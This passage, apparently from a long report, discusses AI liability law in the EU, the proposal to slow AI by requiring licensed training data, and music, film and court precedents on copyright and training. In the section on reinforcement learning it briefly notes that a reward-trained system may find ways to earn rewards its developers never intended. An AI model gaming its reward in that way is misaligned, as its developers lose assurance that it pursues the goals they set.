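The European Union considered but abandoned a law on AI negligence claims. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a company's carelessness caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI.

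The EU did agree on a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles by statute a question that Conway could answer only for one case. If a company withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right. These presumptions address much of the American complaint that victims can't see inside a developer's laboratory.

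A European family in the Raines' position should therefore find it easier to pursue a claim than the Raines. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and sets no cap on damages. The family would still face an argument about whether the defect lay in the software or in its output, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product.

A European company in Hugging Face's position could not claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, and it covers damaged or lost data only if the owner didn't use the data for professional purposes. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so the developer of an open-weight model might escape liability, although a company that built the model into a commercial product would not.

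Developers of frontier models have another possible defence. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the manufacturer last controlled the product. A developer would probably try this defence if its model did something that no existing test could have revealed. Some national laws exclude the defence, so a developer could be liable in one country but not in another for the same model behaviour.

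The directive takes effect only through national legislation, which member states must have in place by 9 December. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, a family would have to sue under the old product liability law and ask the judge to interpret it as far as possible in line with the new rules. The old rules also still apply to models already on the market, unless their developers substantially modify them. This shouldn't matter for long, because developers replace their models so often.

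## The case for requiring permission to train on copyrighted work

A rule requiring developers to get permission for their training data would, unlike tort law, affect a model before it was built. Writers, artists and publishers want such a rule to control and charge for the use of their work. A few people worried about dangerous AI want it because it would leave developers with less data, and perhaps weaker models.

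### Slowing AI by limiting its data

The idea appeared in the autumn of 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users often discuss the risks of AI. The post *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* argued that faster progress leaves safety researchers less time, so slowing it would be worthwhile. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text that they haven't licensed. If the law made them license it, they would have much less to train on and their models would be less capable.

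The post also suggested that donors try to get such a rule by paying for artists to sue OpenAI, which might set a precedent that other developers would have to follow. Artists were already angry that OpenAI had used their work to train its image generator, DALL-E 2, but lawsuits are expensive. The investor Peter Thiel had done something similar when he secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the gossip site Gawker, whose owner went bankrupt in 2016 after losing.

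A comment under *Is GitHub Copilot in legal trouble*, a post about Microsoft's coding assistant, suggests limiting AI's capabilities with a law that applies copyright to training data. In December 2022, the user thehalliard asked in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data* about requiring anyone who scrapes the web to exclude data from people who refuse consent. Even if few people refused, excluding their data might burden developers enough to slow AI development.

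Models are trained on a lot of data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens, small units of data such as a word or part of one. Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, warns that developers may use up the whole indexed web by 2028.

A permission rule could also remove most of that data. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.85 billion images for training AI. Fewer than 0.01% were clearly licensed for unrestricted use, so a developer could safely use fewer than about 585,000 without asking anyone. The developer could buy permission for some of the others, which would make the loss smaller than these figures suggest.

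It is less certain that developers with less data would build much weaker models. In 2024 Willison wrote that nobody had yet trained a model only on openly licensed data that came close to the open-weight models of the time. But few developers had much reason to try, since they could also use data that wasn't openly licensed.

There is better evidence that a permission rule could stop a start-up. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) quotes an investor in the music generator Suno who said that if the company had started out with deals with record labels, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it." An established developer with billions of dollars could more easily wait for licences and pay for them.

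### What creators want

Creators' own reasons for wanting consent don't depend on AI being dangerous. Copyhype (2025), a blog that defends copyright, points out that AI companies pay engineers, chip makers and power companies, and nobody complains that this threatens competition. It argues that authors supply something just as necessary, so they should be able to negotiate a price too. Some object that licensing millions of works is too hard, but the blog replies that most AI companies hardly tried. Meta did look for licences, but gave up after learning that most of the works it wanted were on LibGen, a pirate site.

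*Training Data Governance* (Fagan, 2026) describes how AI summaries threaten the supply of new work. People who read a summary are less likely to visit the website it came from, so the site loses income. If enough sites cut back or put up paywalls, AI developers will have less good material to train on. *Tool Without A Handle* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2024) argues for a compulsory licensing scheme regardless of how courts rule on fair use, partly because the market for AI tools already fails creators.

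Creators and people who want slower AI development both gain if an artist wins in court, but their interests differ when the developer offers to pay. By April 2026, according to Jurcys and Fenwick, rights holders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals. In one of them, OpenAI got access to News Corp's publications for a reported $250 million or more. The deal was a success for the publisher but not for people who wanted OpenAI to slow down, because OpenAI can afford the cost and the more reliable text may even have improved its models.

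Jurcys and Fenwick want to make such deals much easier by having AI agents negotiate for individual creators. If that worked, it would remove most of the difficulty the LessWrong proposal relies on.

The plan to copy Thiel has a similar problem. Thiel and Hogan both wanted Gawker to lose, but an artist who sues OpenAI may be happy to license the work for a payment. Under American legal ethics rules, the client decides whether to settle, even if somebody else pays the lawyers. A donor could therefore spend millions of dollars on a case that ends with OpenAI training on the same pictures as before.

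The two groups' goals are closest when creators want to refuse altogether. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would make AI companies liable for training on a work without first getting explicit consent. An artist who doesn't want their work in a training set at any price would support that, and so would someone who hopes that many artists will refuse. A statutory licence would disappoint both, because it would let companies train on the work without the artist's consent.

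### Samples and cover versions

American music law shows how much an owner's right to refuse matters, because it treats cover versions and samples differently. *Mix a Little Bit of Ah Ah*, from Can't Get Much Higher, explains that a cover is a new recording of a whole song, while a sample reuses part of an existing recording. Once a song is released, anyone may record a cover under a statutory licence without asking the songwriter. For most songs the royalty was 9.1 cents a copy from 2006 to 2022, rising to 12 cents in 2023. A musician who wants to sample a record generally needs consent from the owners of both the song and the recording, and either can refuse.

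Many musicians sampled without asking permission until *Grand Upright v. Warner*, which Judge Kevin Duffy decided on 17 December 1991. The rapper Biz Markie had asked for permission to use part of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)", did not get it, and used it anyway. Duffy opened his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal" and ordered the defendants to stop selling the recording. The Austin Chronicle's *All Samples Cleared* says the ruling changed hip-hop and was arguably the most important in music history.

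In 2005 a federal appeals court went further. Quimbee's *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films* describes the sample as two seconds of a Funkadelic guitar solo, lowered in pitch and looped for seven seconds. The court wrote "Get a license or do not sample", in a tone that Charles Cronin's commentary compares to Duffy's. Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed in *VMG Salsoul v. Madonna* (2016), holding that a snippet in Madonna's "Vogue" didn't infringe because a general audience wouldn't recognise where it came from. Whether a tiny sample needs a licence still depends on which court hears the case.

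The need for consent made some kinds of album unaffordable. Willey (2014), in a submission to the Copyright Office, cites an estimate of what two hip-hop albums would have lost under the later rules: $4.47 a copy for Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* and $7.87 a copy for the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique*. By comparison, an album of 15 cover versions at 9.1 cents each would owe songwriters about $1.37 a copy. The estimates assume that the musicians pay before the album comes out. Someone who asks for permission after finishing a track will probably pay more, because the owner knows that a refusal would waste the work.

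The effect on how much musicians sampled is less clear. Claire Mcleish studied hip-hop songs from the Billboard charts of 1988 to 1993 and found that the average number of samples per song fell. But tastes were also changing in those years, and there is no comparison group unaffected by the ruling. Sampling also survived. In *State of Sampling*, Tracklib, a company that sells cleared samples, counts 28 samples in the top 100 songs of 2018, compared with 15 in 2008.

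Cover versions, by contrast, fell from 32% of number ones in the early years of the Hot 100 chart to 3% more recently, according to Can't Get Much Higher, although anyone could still record one for a few cents a copy. Fashion seems to affect the charts at least as much as the licensing rule does. The need for consent probably did the most damage to music that combined dozens of recordings. In Tracklib's 2018 count, no song had more than four samples. AI training combines far more works than any album, so it is more like the albums that became unaffordable than the hit with one sample.

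### Clearing the rights to a documentary

Documentary makers often need permission to use songs, news footage, photographs and film clips. For *Untold Stories* (Aufderheide and Jaszi, 2004), students and faculty at American University interviewed 45 documentary makers about finished films, abandoned projects and other people's use of their work. The researchers found the film-makers through business contacts and festival catalogues, and let them check the summaries of their interviews. Because the sample wasn't random, the study can't show how common each problem they reported was, but it describes in detail how film-makers get permission.

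Clearing rights could cost more than the rest of a film. Jonathan Caouette estimated that *Tarnation*, a home-made film about his family, had cost $218 in cash, but the final cost was $400,000, most of it to clear rights. Finding the owners also took time. Jack Walsh wanted about 15 seconds of the film *Dead Man Walking*, and the studio agreed for about $6,000. He then needed consent from the actors in the scenes, including the estate of one who had died, and from the composer and musicians. The associate producer spent weeks on it, and the bill rose to about $8,500.

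Some owners refused permission. John de Graaf offered Disney up to $5,000 for five seconds of *Alice in Wonderland*, and Disney wouldn't sell at any price. Grace Guggenheim couldn't reissue her father's Oscar-winning film about Robert Kennedy because a cameraman didn't want his footage reused, even though members of the Kennedy family had tried to persuade him.

An owner who holds out can also raise the price of the other licences. Many licences contain a "most favoured nation" clause, which entitles each owner to the highest fee any of them gets. Katy Chevigny was paying $500 a song for the film *Nuyorican Dream* when the owner of "Happy Birthday" asked for around $2,000. If the film had used 20 songs, agreeing would have raised the music bill from $10,000 to $40,000, on a total budget of $150,000. Chevigny's lawyer advised her to tell the broadcaster that it couldn't show the film. She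 risked saying nothing, and the owner accepted $500 at about the time of the first broadcast.

Film-makers might have relied on fair use for some clips, but broadcasters won't show a film without errors and omissions insurance, which for films covers copyright claims. The insurers demand a record of every clearance, and the film-maker Jon Else called them the "chokepoint". Public television refused to show Robert Stone's *Satellite Sky* until he cleared the films behind some old trailers, even though the trailers were in the public domain. Clearing them cost his company $25,000. The need for permission stopped uses that the law probably allowed.

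The number of films this prevented is unknown. When Aufderheide and Jaszi asked film-makers about dream projects, nearly all denied having given one up over copyright. The director Jeffrey Tuchman said that "self-censorship" was far more common, because professionals don't pursue ideas they know they can't clear. In the Los Angeles Times' *Copyright isn't the last word*, Aufderheide added that film-makers asked people to turn off their televisions, or replaced the programmes on screen. But some of this caution was reversible. Aufderheide (2007) reports in *How Documentary Filmmakers Overcame their Fear of Quoting* that fair use became much more usable once film-makers agreed on what it allowed and said so publicly.

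### *Eyes on the Prize*

The best-known example was *Eyes on the Prize*, a 14-hour television series about the American civil rights movement. The first part aired in 1987 and reached millions of viewers as well as American classrooms. Archive material made up about half of each episode. The producers were short of money, so they bought only five-year licences for the footage. When the licences ran out, nobody could broadcast the series or sell new copies.

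Sheila Curran Bernard, who worked on the second season of *Eyes on the Prize*, says in *Eyes on the Rights* that the series contained up to 130 copyrighted songs, and that an excerpt that had cost $1,500 might now cost as much as $8,000. Clearing the music could take a year or longer. Else put the cost of renewing all the rights at $500,000. In February 2005, the Associated Press' *Trying to get 'Eyes on the Prize' back in view* reported that activists were organising a nationwide screening and had put illegal copies online.

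Refusals weren't the main obstacle. The lawyer in charge of the renewal told Bernard that no owner contacted so far had refused, though some had quoted unwelcome prices. Two foundations then paid for most of the licences, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Eyes on the Prize Out of Copyright Limbo*, and the producers replaced the material they couldn't clear. Public television showed the series again in 2006, for the first time since 1993. Part of it reached DVD in 2010, according to Techdirt's *Part Of Civil Rights Documentary Finally Coming Out On DVD* (2010).

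This example is mixed evidence that a permission rule would slow AI. The rule kept an important series off television for 13 years, but half a million dollars would have solved most of the problem, and that is a trivial sum for Tamarack.

### From one film to a training set

But Tamarack would need far more permissions than a film-maker. According to Willison (2025), the suit that Anthropic settled involved about 500,000 pirated books. The table shows the cost of spending one hour per work to find the owner and ask for a licence, assuming that labour costs $100 an hour and a full-time year is 2,000 hours. It excludes licence fees.

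| Works to clear | Number | Labour | Cost of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted songs in *Eyes on the Prize* | Up to 130 | 130 hours | $13,000 |
| Pirated books in the Anthropic suit | About 500,000 | 250 years | $50 million |
| Images in LAION-5B | About 5.85 billion | 2.9 million years | $585 billion |

An hour per work is optimistic, because Walsh's team spent weeks on 15 seconds of film. Even so, the table suggests that a permission rule would affect books and web pages very differently. Tamarack could hire 250 people and request permission for half a million books in a year. Anthropic has already spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning books, according to Copyhype, but no company could ask the owners of several billion images one at a time.

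Tamarack wouldn't have to, because one contract with a publisher or picture agency can cover thousands of works. It would license the large collections and leave out works whose owners it couldn't find. If its contracts contained most favoured nation clauses, one expensive deal could raise the price of the others, as one nearly did for Chevigny. The largest loss would probably be the ordinary web pages and pictures whose owners nobody can identify. A rule that let Tamarack use those without consent if it paid into a fund would give it back most of the data.

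AI also has no equivalent of the insurer who won't cover an uncleared film. Tuchman complained of having to clear every image despite also promising to cover a broadcaster's losses. AI developers often make the same kind of promise to business customers, who then use the model without asking for proof that the training data was cleared. Some companies display a trust mark for models trained only on work they had permission to use, but customers can still buy from other developers.

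Copying by AI developers is also much harder to detect. O'Sullivan could hear his own song on Biz Markie's record, and a studio can recognise its clip in a documentary, but a novelist usually can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether the developer copied her book. Copyhype notes that even the existence of Anthropic's scanned collection was "a closely guarded trade secret" until a lawsuit revealed it. The European Union requires some disclosure about training data, partly so that owners can enforce their rights or ask for a deal. Critics cited by Jurcys and Fenwick think disclosure will mostly help large rights holders, who can afford to act on what they learn.

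Finally, most individual works matter much less to a model than to a film. *Eyes on the Prize* shows Martin Luther King's staff singing "Happy Birthday" to him. No other song could replace it, and the editor spent about four months getting the fee down to something the production could afford. Tamarack doesn't need any particular novel. Owners could hold up a model only if a large share of those who own some kind of material refused together, and kept refusing while Tamarack offered each of them more money.

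## The case against using copyright to slow AI

Even people who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether it would help if enough owners refused together and Tamarack had to train its next model on much less text. Copyright scholars and civil liberties groups expect a permission rule to hurt researchers and do little for artists. Others fear that it would make the United States lose its lead over China.

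### Less text, but not necessarily less danger

Some people who replied to the 2022 LessWrong post that proposed the idea shared its aim but doubted the method. As the nerve-agent example showed, a developer can comply with copyright law without making its model any safer. One of the two federal judges who ruled for developers in 2025 objected to Anthropic's library of pirated books, but not to training on books the company had bought. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, point out that developers who can't use pirate libraries will scan second-hand copies instead. At $10 each, half a million books would cost Tamarack $5 million, plus the cost of scanning.

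One worry, raised in a reply, was that scarce text would push developers towards a more dangerous kind of AI. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, learned by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and gets a reward when it succeeds, so it needs far less human writing. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without needing anyone's writing. A text predictor mostly imitates people, whereas a system that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers never intended. Another reply countered that the most powerful systems would probably combine a large language model with reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text would delay them too.

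The second prediction has held up better. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, write code and act as agents, but they mostly apply it to models that, like Inkling, have already learned from huge amounts of text. Synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, hasn't replaced human writing either. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text from OpenAI's models, which had learned from human writing.

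Developers made these changes without any permission rule, and they may have to go further as they run out of public text. A permission rule would make that shortage come sooner. It would probably shift some spending towards reinforcement learning, but the fear that developers would replace training on text with reinforcement learning seems overstated, since so far they have needed both.

Another reply warned that the rule would favour giant companies and countries with little respect for the law. Google has already scanned 40 million books, according to Carrier and Slater, and Google's and Meta's terms of service let them train on what their users post. Start-ups have neither advantage. The companies that remained would be those most able to build dangerous models, though having fewer competitors might reduce racing. Carrier and Slater also expect copyright owners to neglect licences that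 earn them little, such as those for models that researchers train to study AI, which some safety research depends on.

The bluntest critic called it evil to ban such models indirectly, and said that anyone who wants a ban should argue for one openly. That seems too harsh if the artists' complaints are genuine, because people often support the same law for different reasons. But the indirect route may fail in practice. An artist who sues OpenAI has to complain about lost control or income, so a judge will look for a remedy that restores those things, which may not reduce the risk that worries the donor.

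### What stronger rights would do for artists and researchers

Craig (2025), in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, accepts that AI threatens creators and the public, but warns its critics against using copyright simply because it is available. Craig, a law professor in Toronto, thinks three mistaken beliefs tempt them:

- anything of value must be somebody's property
- copying without permission is wrong in itself
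- stronger copyright would rescue struggling artists.

Craig argues that training an AI model on a novel shouldn't require the author's consent, because training turns the novel into statistics and nobody reads or enjoys it in the process. Craig also calls copyright a trap, because the powerful companies that gain from new rights will fight to keep them, making the rights almost impossible to remove.

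*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, doubts that money from copyright claims would reach artists. Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for most individuals, and the companies that own or manage their work may keep any money they win. The essay also objects that copyright would reward the people who wrote the training data but not those who labelled it, often for low pay.

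The music business offers some evidence that licensing deals may do little for artists. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* reprints an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, which says that Google reportedly paid one record label more than $400 million and that Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% of its shares. Artists often saw little of this money. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had trained on more than two billion images when it was worth about $1 billion. Carrier and Slater calculate that selling the whole company then would have raised a one-time payment of at most 50 cents per image. Authors will receive more from Anthropic's settlement, about $1,500 a book, but that is compensation for piracy and not a regular income.

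A reader commenting under the Techdirt article makes the fair objection that if artists get little because they have no bargaining power, we should give them more of it, not take away a right. The reader adds that many creators care about controlling their work as well as being paid for it.

The burden on research may be a stronger objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that researchers analyse large collections of text more often in countries where the law protects this from copyright claims. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that if developers had to license scientific papers, only a few rich institutions might be able to build models of the scientific literature. Copyright owners can also keep out competitors by refusing to license their work. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to train a legal search tool on summaries of court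 decisions from Westlaw, the leading service. Westlaw refused to license them and sued, and the cost of the lawsuit forced Ross to close.

These critics say that a permission rule would make some training impossible, which is the outcome hoped for in the LessWrong post. But their evidence suggests that the rule would stop academics and start-ups well before it stopped a company like Tamarack.

### China, Japan and training abroad

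In mid-2025 President Trump dismissed the idea of paying for every work used in training as "not doable", according to Jurcys and Fenwick. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, go further and call the copyright suits an existential threat to American AI companies. An article in The Republic works out the worst case for Stability AI, which Getty Images accuses of copying 12 million pictures:

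$$12\text{ million} \times \$150{,}000 = \$1.8\text{ trillion}$$

This estimate assumes the maximum statutory damages for every picture. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 a book, or 2% of the maximum. A bill at that rate could still ruin a small company, but the largest developers can pay it.

Hwang and Levine argue that Chinese developers face no comparable threat from copyright. China's 2023 rules require companies to respect intellectual property when they train models for the public, but exempt models for industry and research. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained a model on books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, which Hwang and Levine say technically broke those rules. The Chinese government is also setting up exchanges where developers can get data. If an American rule requiring permission to train on copyrighted work slowed only American companies,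 a developer elsewhere might still build a dangerous model.

Developers could also move their training to a country with more permissive copyright law. Japan amended its law in 2018 to let anyone use a work, as far as necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses, such as data analysis. The exception covers commercial developers, and copyright owners can't opt out just by objecting. It doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, as when a developer copies a database that the owner sells for data analysis. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has said that the exception doesn't cover training that aims to reproduce a particular creator's expression, because the developer then intends people to enjoy that expression. Hwang and Levine list Singapore and Israel as other possible havens.

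American copyright law generally doesn't apply to copying done entirely in another country. If Tamarack collected the novelist's books and trained its model in Osaka, she would probably have no American claim over the training. She might still have a claim if Tamarack then brought the model to the United States. If the model's weights contain her novels, Tamarack may infringe her copyright by copying the weights onto a server in Ohio. It could also be liable if the model gave American users long passages from her books.

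European courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can infringe copyright. Getty sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training because it couldn't show that any training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The same month, a Munich court decided that song lyrics memorised by a model could infringe copyright, as Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* notes.

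Senftleben (2025) explains in *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* that the European Union's AI Act seeks to make developers respect owners' opt-outs wherever they train. But the Act states this aim in its preamble, which isn't binding in itself, and regulators, not authors, enforce the Act. Training abroad therefore removes much but not all of a developer's copyright risk. It may also be inconvenient, since the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputers by Hwang and Levine's count.

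### Two models of what happens when developers pay

Two economic models published in 2026 examine what would happen if developers had to pay creators and did so. Neither suggests that AI would get worse.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models one AI company that buys from many creators. The company wants to give users the best possible answer, and each creator supplies an estimate of it. Each estimate contains two errors. One is the creator's own and shrinks with effort. The other comes from trends or prejudices that creators share to different degrees, and the estimates of original creators contain very little of it.

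Suppose an original creator makes an effort $h$ at a cost of $\frac{c}{2}h^2$, so that each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. Each unit of effort adds one unit to the value of the company's model. The best effort for society makes the value minus the cost as large as possible:

$$h - \frac{c}{2}h^2 \quad \text{is largest at} \quad h = \frac{1}{c}$$

But the company has to offer a price of $ch$ per unit to get that much effort, and it pays this price for every unit. Its profit from the creator is therefore

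$$h - ch^2 \quad \text{which is largest at} \quad h = \frac{1}{2c}$$

The company buys only half the ideal effort, because buying less lowers the price it pays for every unit. When a very large number of creators all follow the same trend, it buys about 79%. Their work is so repetitive that even the ideal effort from each is small, and the company gains little by cutting it further. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty".

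A second version of the model follows the market over time. As AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. The price the company pays for work falls, and original creators may leave the market. If they do, the AI's quality reaches a ceiling, however much ordinary work the company buys. This version assumes that the company seeks only immediate profit and pays everyone the same rate.

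The proposed remedy is an organisation that bargains for all the creators. The company would pay the organisation a price for effort plus a lump sum, and the organisation would divide the money according to each creator's contribution. In theory this restores the ideal level of effort, but only if the organisation knows how original each creator is.

In the economic model, creators earn nothing and stop working if the company can copy for free, because they are assumed to have no other customers, whereas real novelists have readers. Still, the model is a problem for anyone who hopes that paying creators would slow AI, because payment in the model leads to better AI than free copying does.

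In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of business, such as a stock photo website that also sells AI-generated pictures. The website has two creators, one better than the other. Customers can buy either creator's picture, which may not quite suit their taste, or have the AI make one that does. The website sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for the AI's. If a creator leaves, the website also loses her training data.

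Without compensation, creators must let the website train on their work, and they earn only from their own sales. The website therefore keeps the price of their pictures low enough for the weaker creator to stay. With compensation, creators can opt out of training, and those who don't receive part of the AI's revenue. The weaker creator will then stay even if nobody buys her pictures, so the website can raise the price of human work and send more customers to the AI. The table shows one of the paper's numerical examples, in which the better creator's pictures have a quality of 0.7 and the weaker creator's 0.4.

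| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from the better creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Customers who use the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both creators are better off with compensation, and the weaker one's income rises about fifteenfold. Customers are worse off because human work costs more. The quality of the AI is the same with or without compensation.

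The result depends on creators being able to take their data with them. If the website can keep using old pictures, it has less reason to protect creators' sales. The displacement can also disappear if the AI is hard enough to use. Tamarack doesn't sell novels alongside its AI model, so the pricing effect may not apply to it. Still, the economic model shows that a payment rule can make creators richer while people use AI more.

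### Whether licences could cover the data

Defenders of a permission rule reply that its critics exaggerate the difficulty. Developers have already signed hundreds of licensing deals, and Copyhype complained that most developers had hardly tried to get permission before copying. In 2025, the judge in a suit against Meta wrote that if the works are as necessary as the companies claim, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Authors Alliance objects in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) that he brushed aside evidence that the cost and logistics of licensing would be prohibitive.

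In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) argues that existing deals are weaker evidence than they seem that developers can license their training data. Some of the deals buy reliable access to data rather than permission to copy it. Reddit, for example, sells access to its users' posts but doesn't own the copyright in them. The large copyright owners also have too little text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which would take the *New York Times* about 316,000 years to write. This is a good argument that a few big deals can't replace the web as a source of text, but it doesn't show that developers couldn't license much more than they do.

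Collective licensing, in which an organisation licenses the work of all its members at once and shares out the fees, could reach more owners. Gervais and Finlay recommend such organisations for AI in *Collective Management* (2026), a paper published by the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences. A Swedish music society announced a licence for AI in September 2025, and a British body has announced one for AI training. But Wolters Kluwer points out that a voluntary scheme covers only the owners who join, and many small creators won't have heard of it.

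Dividing the money is also difficult. ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, knows roughly which songs people play. Nobody can yet tell which works influenced a chatbot's answer, so Sag expects that a similar body for language models could do no better than pay everyone an equal share. If it collected $1 billion a year and divided it among two billion people who had written something online, each would get 50 cents, which is below ASCAP's $1 minimum for bank transfers.

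A statutory licence would let developers train models without first finding the copyright owners. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) compares the options for the European Parliament and finds that a statutory licence is usually best for society. Developers would get access to nearly everything, and creators would have a reason to keep producing work. A market based on individual permission would do worse, because clearing rights is expensive and the resulting data would be less representative.

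International copyright treaties may rule out a compulsory licence for almost everything online, because they allow exceptions only in "certain special cases". In March 2026 the European Parliament asked for help with voluntary collective licences instead.

### The price of a workable licence

If one of these schemes worked, it would remove most of the burden that was supposed to slow AI. Asking the owners of all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B for permission would take about $585 billion of labour, on the assumptions used earlier. Suppose a statutory licence let Tamarack use them all for 12 cents each, the 2023 royalty on a copy of a cover version. It would pay

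$$5.85\text{ billion} \times \$0.12 = \$702\text{ million}$$

and would not have to contact anyone. That is a lot of money, but a company worth $50 billion can afford it. Peukert also expects end users to bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices, which would leave developers with much the same reason to train large models as before.

A higher royalty could still slow Tamarack down. At $10 an image, the bill would be $58.5 billion, more than the company is worth. But a regulator that had to keep works widely available would have no reason to choose such a price. A government that wanted to make dangerous training more expensive could tax the largest training runs directly, and Tamarack couldn't avoid the tax by using different images.

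## What copyright suits have cost AI developers and changed

What AI developers in the United States pay to train on copyrighted work depends on lawsuits and the deals they make to avoid them, because no regulator sets a price. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that more than 100 US suits are pending over generative AI, meaning models that produce text, pictures or music. Most of the suits challenge training. Only a few judges have ruled on whether training is fair use, and even those who reached the same result disagreed about why.

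### Anthropic's two libraries

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It had later bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It trained models on books from both collections.

Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' suit against Anthropic in June 2025, before any trial. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) sums up the result as fair use for the training but not for the library of pirated books. Alsup thought the training was fair because the models learned from the books how to write something different, and the authors didn't allege that Anthropic's chatbot had given anyone copies of their work. They did complain that AI would flood the market with competing books, which he compared to complaining that schools teach children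 to write well.

Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had replaced each paper copy it owned with a digital one and hadn't distributed the digital copy. Alsup treated the pirated copies differently because each one took the place of a sale. Anthropic had also kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on, so he wouldn't excuse the downloads as a step in training. Buying a book later didn't cancel the liability for having pirated it, though it might reduce the damages.

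Under this ruling, the novelist has no claim if Tamarack bought and scanned her books. If Tamarack downloaded them from a pirate site and kept them, she can sue over those copies, but not over the model.

### Meta's win over thirteen authors

Two days later another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued because Meta trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm.

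The plaintiffs' first argument was that Llama could reproduce their books, but the experts in the case could get it to produce no more than about 50 words from any of them. Lemley and Cooper cite later research that has extracted much longer passages of some books from other models, so this argument may succeed for a different author. The plaintiffs' second argument was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria called that circular, because an author is entitled to a fee for training only if training isn't fair use, the question he had to decide.

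The judge who heard thirteen authors' suit against Meta thought they should have relied on the Copyright Office's theory that machine-written books dilute the market, which he expected to succeed often. He ruled for Meta because the authors had barely mentioned the theory and had no evidence for it, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The ruling binds only those thirteen authors.

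Chhabria also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because one person with a model can produce far more competing books than well-taught pupils can. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, calls dilution a "new, untested theory" and objects to counting harm from new works that infringe nobody's copyright. The objection is serious because copyright has never protected novelists from competition with other novelists. Even a judge who accepts the theory will want evidence that machine-written books reduced the plaintiff's sales, and that effect will be hard to separate from everything else that affects book sales.

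*Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) points out that the judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated downloading as a separate act that needed its own justification, while Chhabria judged it together with the training it was for. Both companies had used some of the same pirate libraries, but Anthropic faced a trial over its downloads, while Meta faced only the narrower claim that it had shared pieces of the books with other users while downloading them.

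### The first appellate ruling

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerned a much simpler kind of AI. Ross's legal search engine answered questions by finding relevant passages in about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, Ross paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors place above each opinion.

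The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts himself and found that the contractor had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes. He ruled for Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, after changing his mind about his 2023 decision (Bibas, 2025). The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them "for a highly similar purpose" while aspiring to compete directly with Westlaw.

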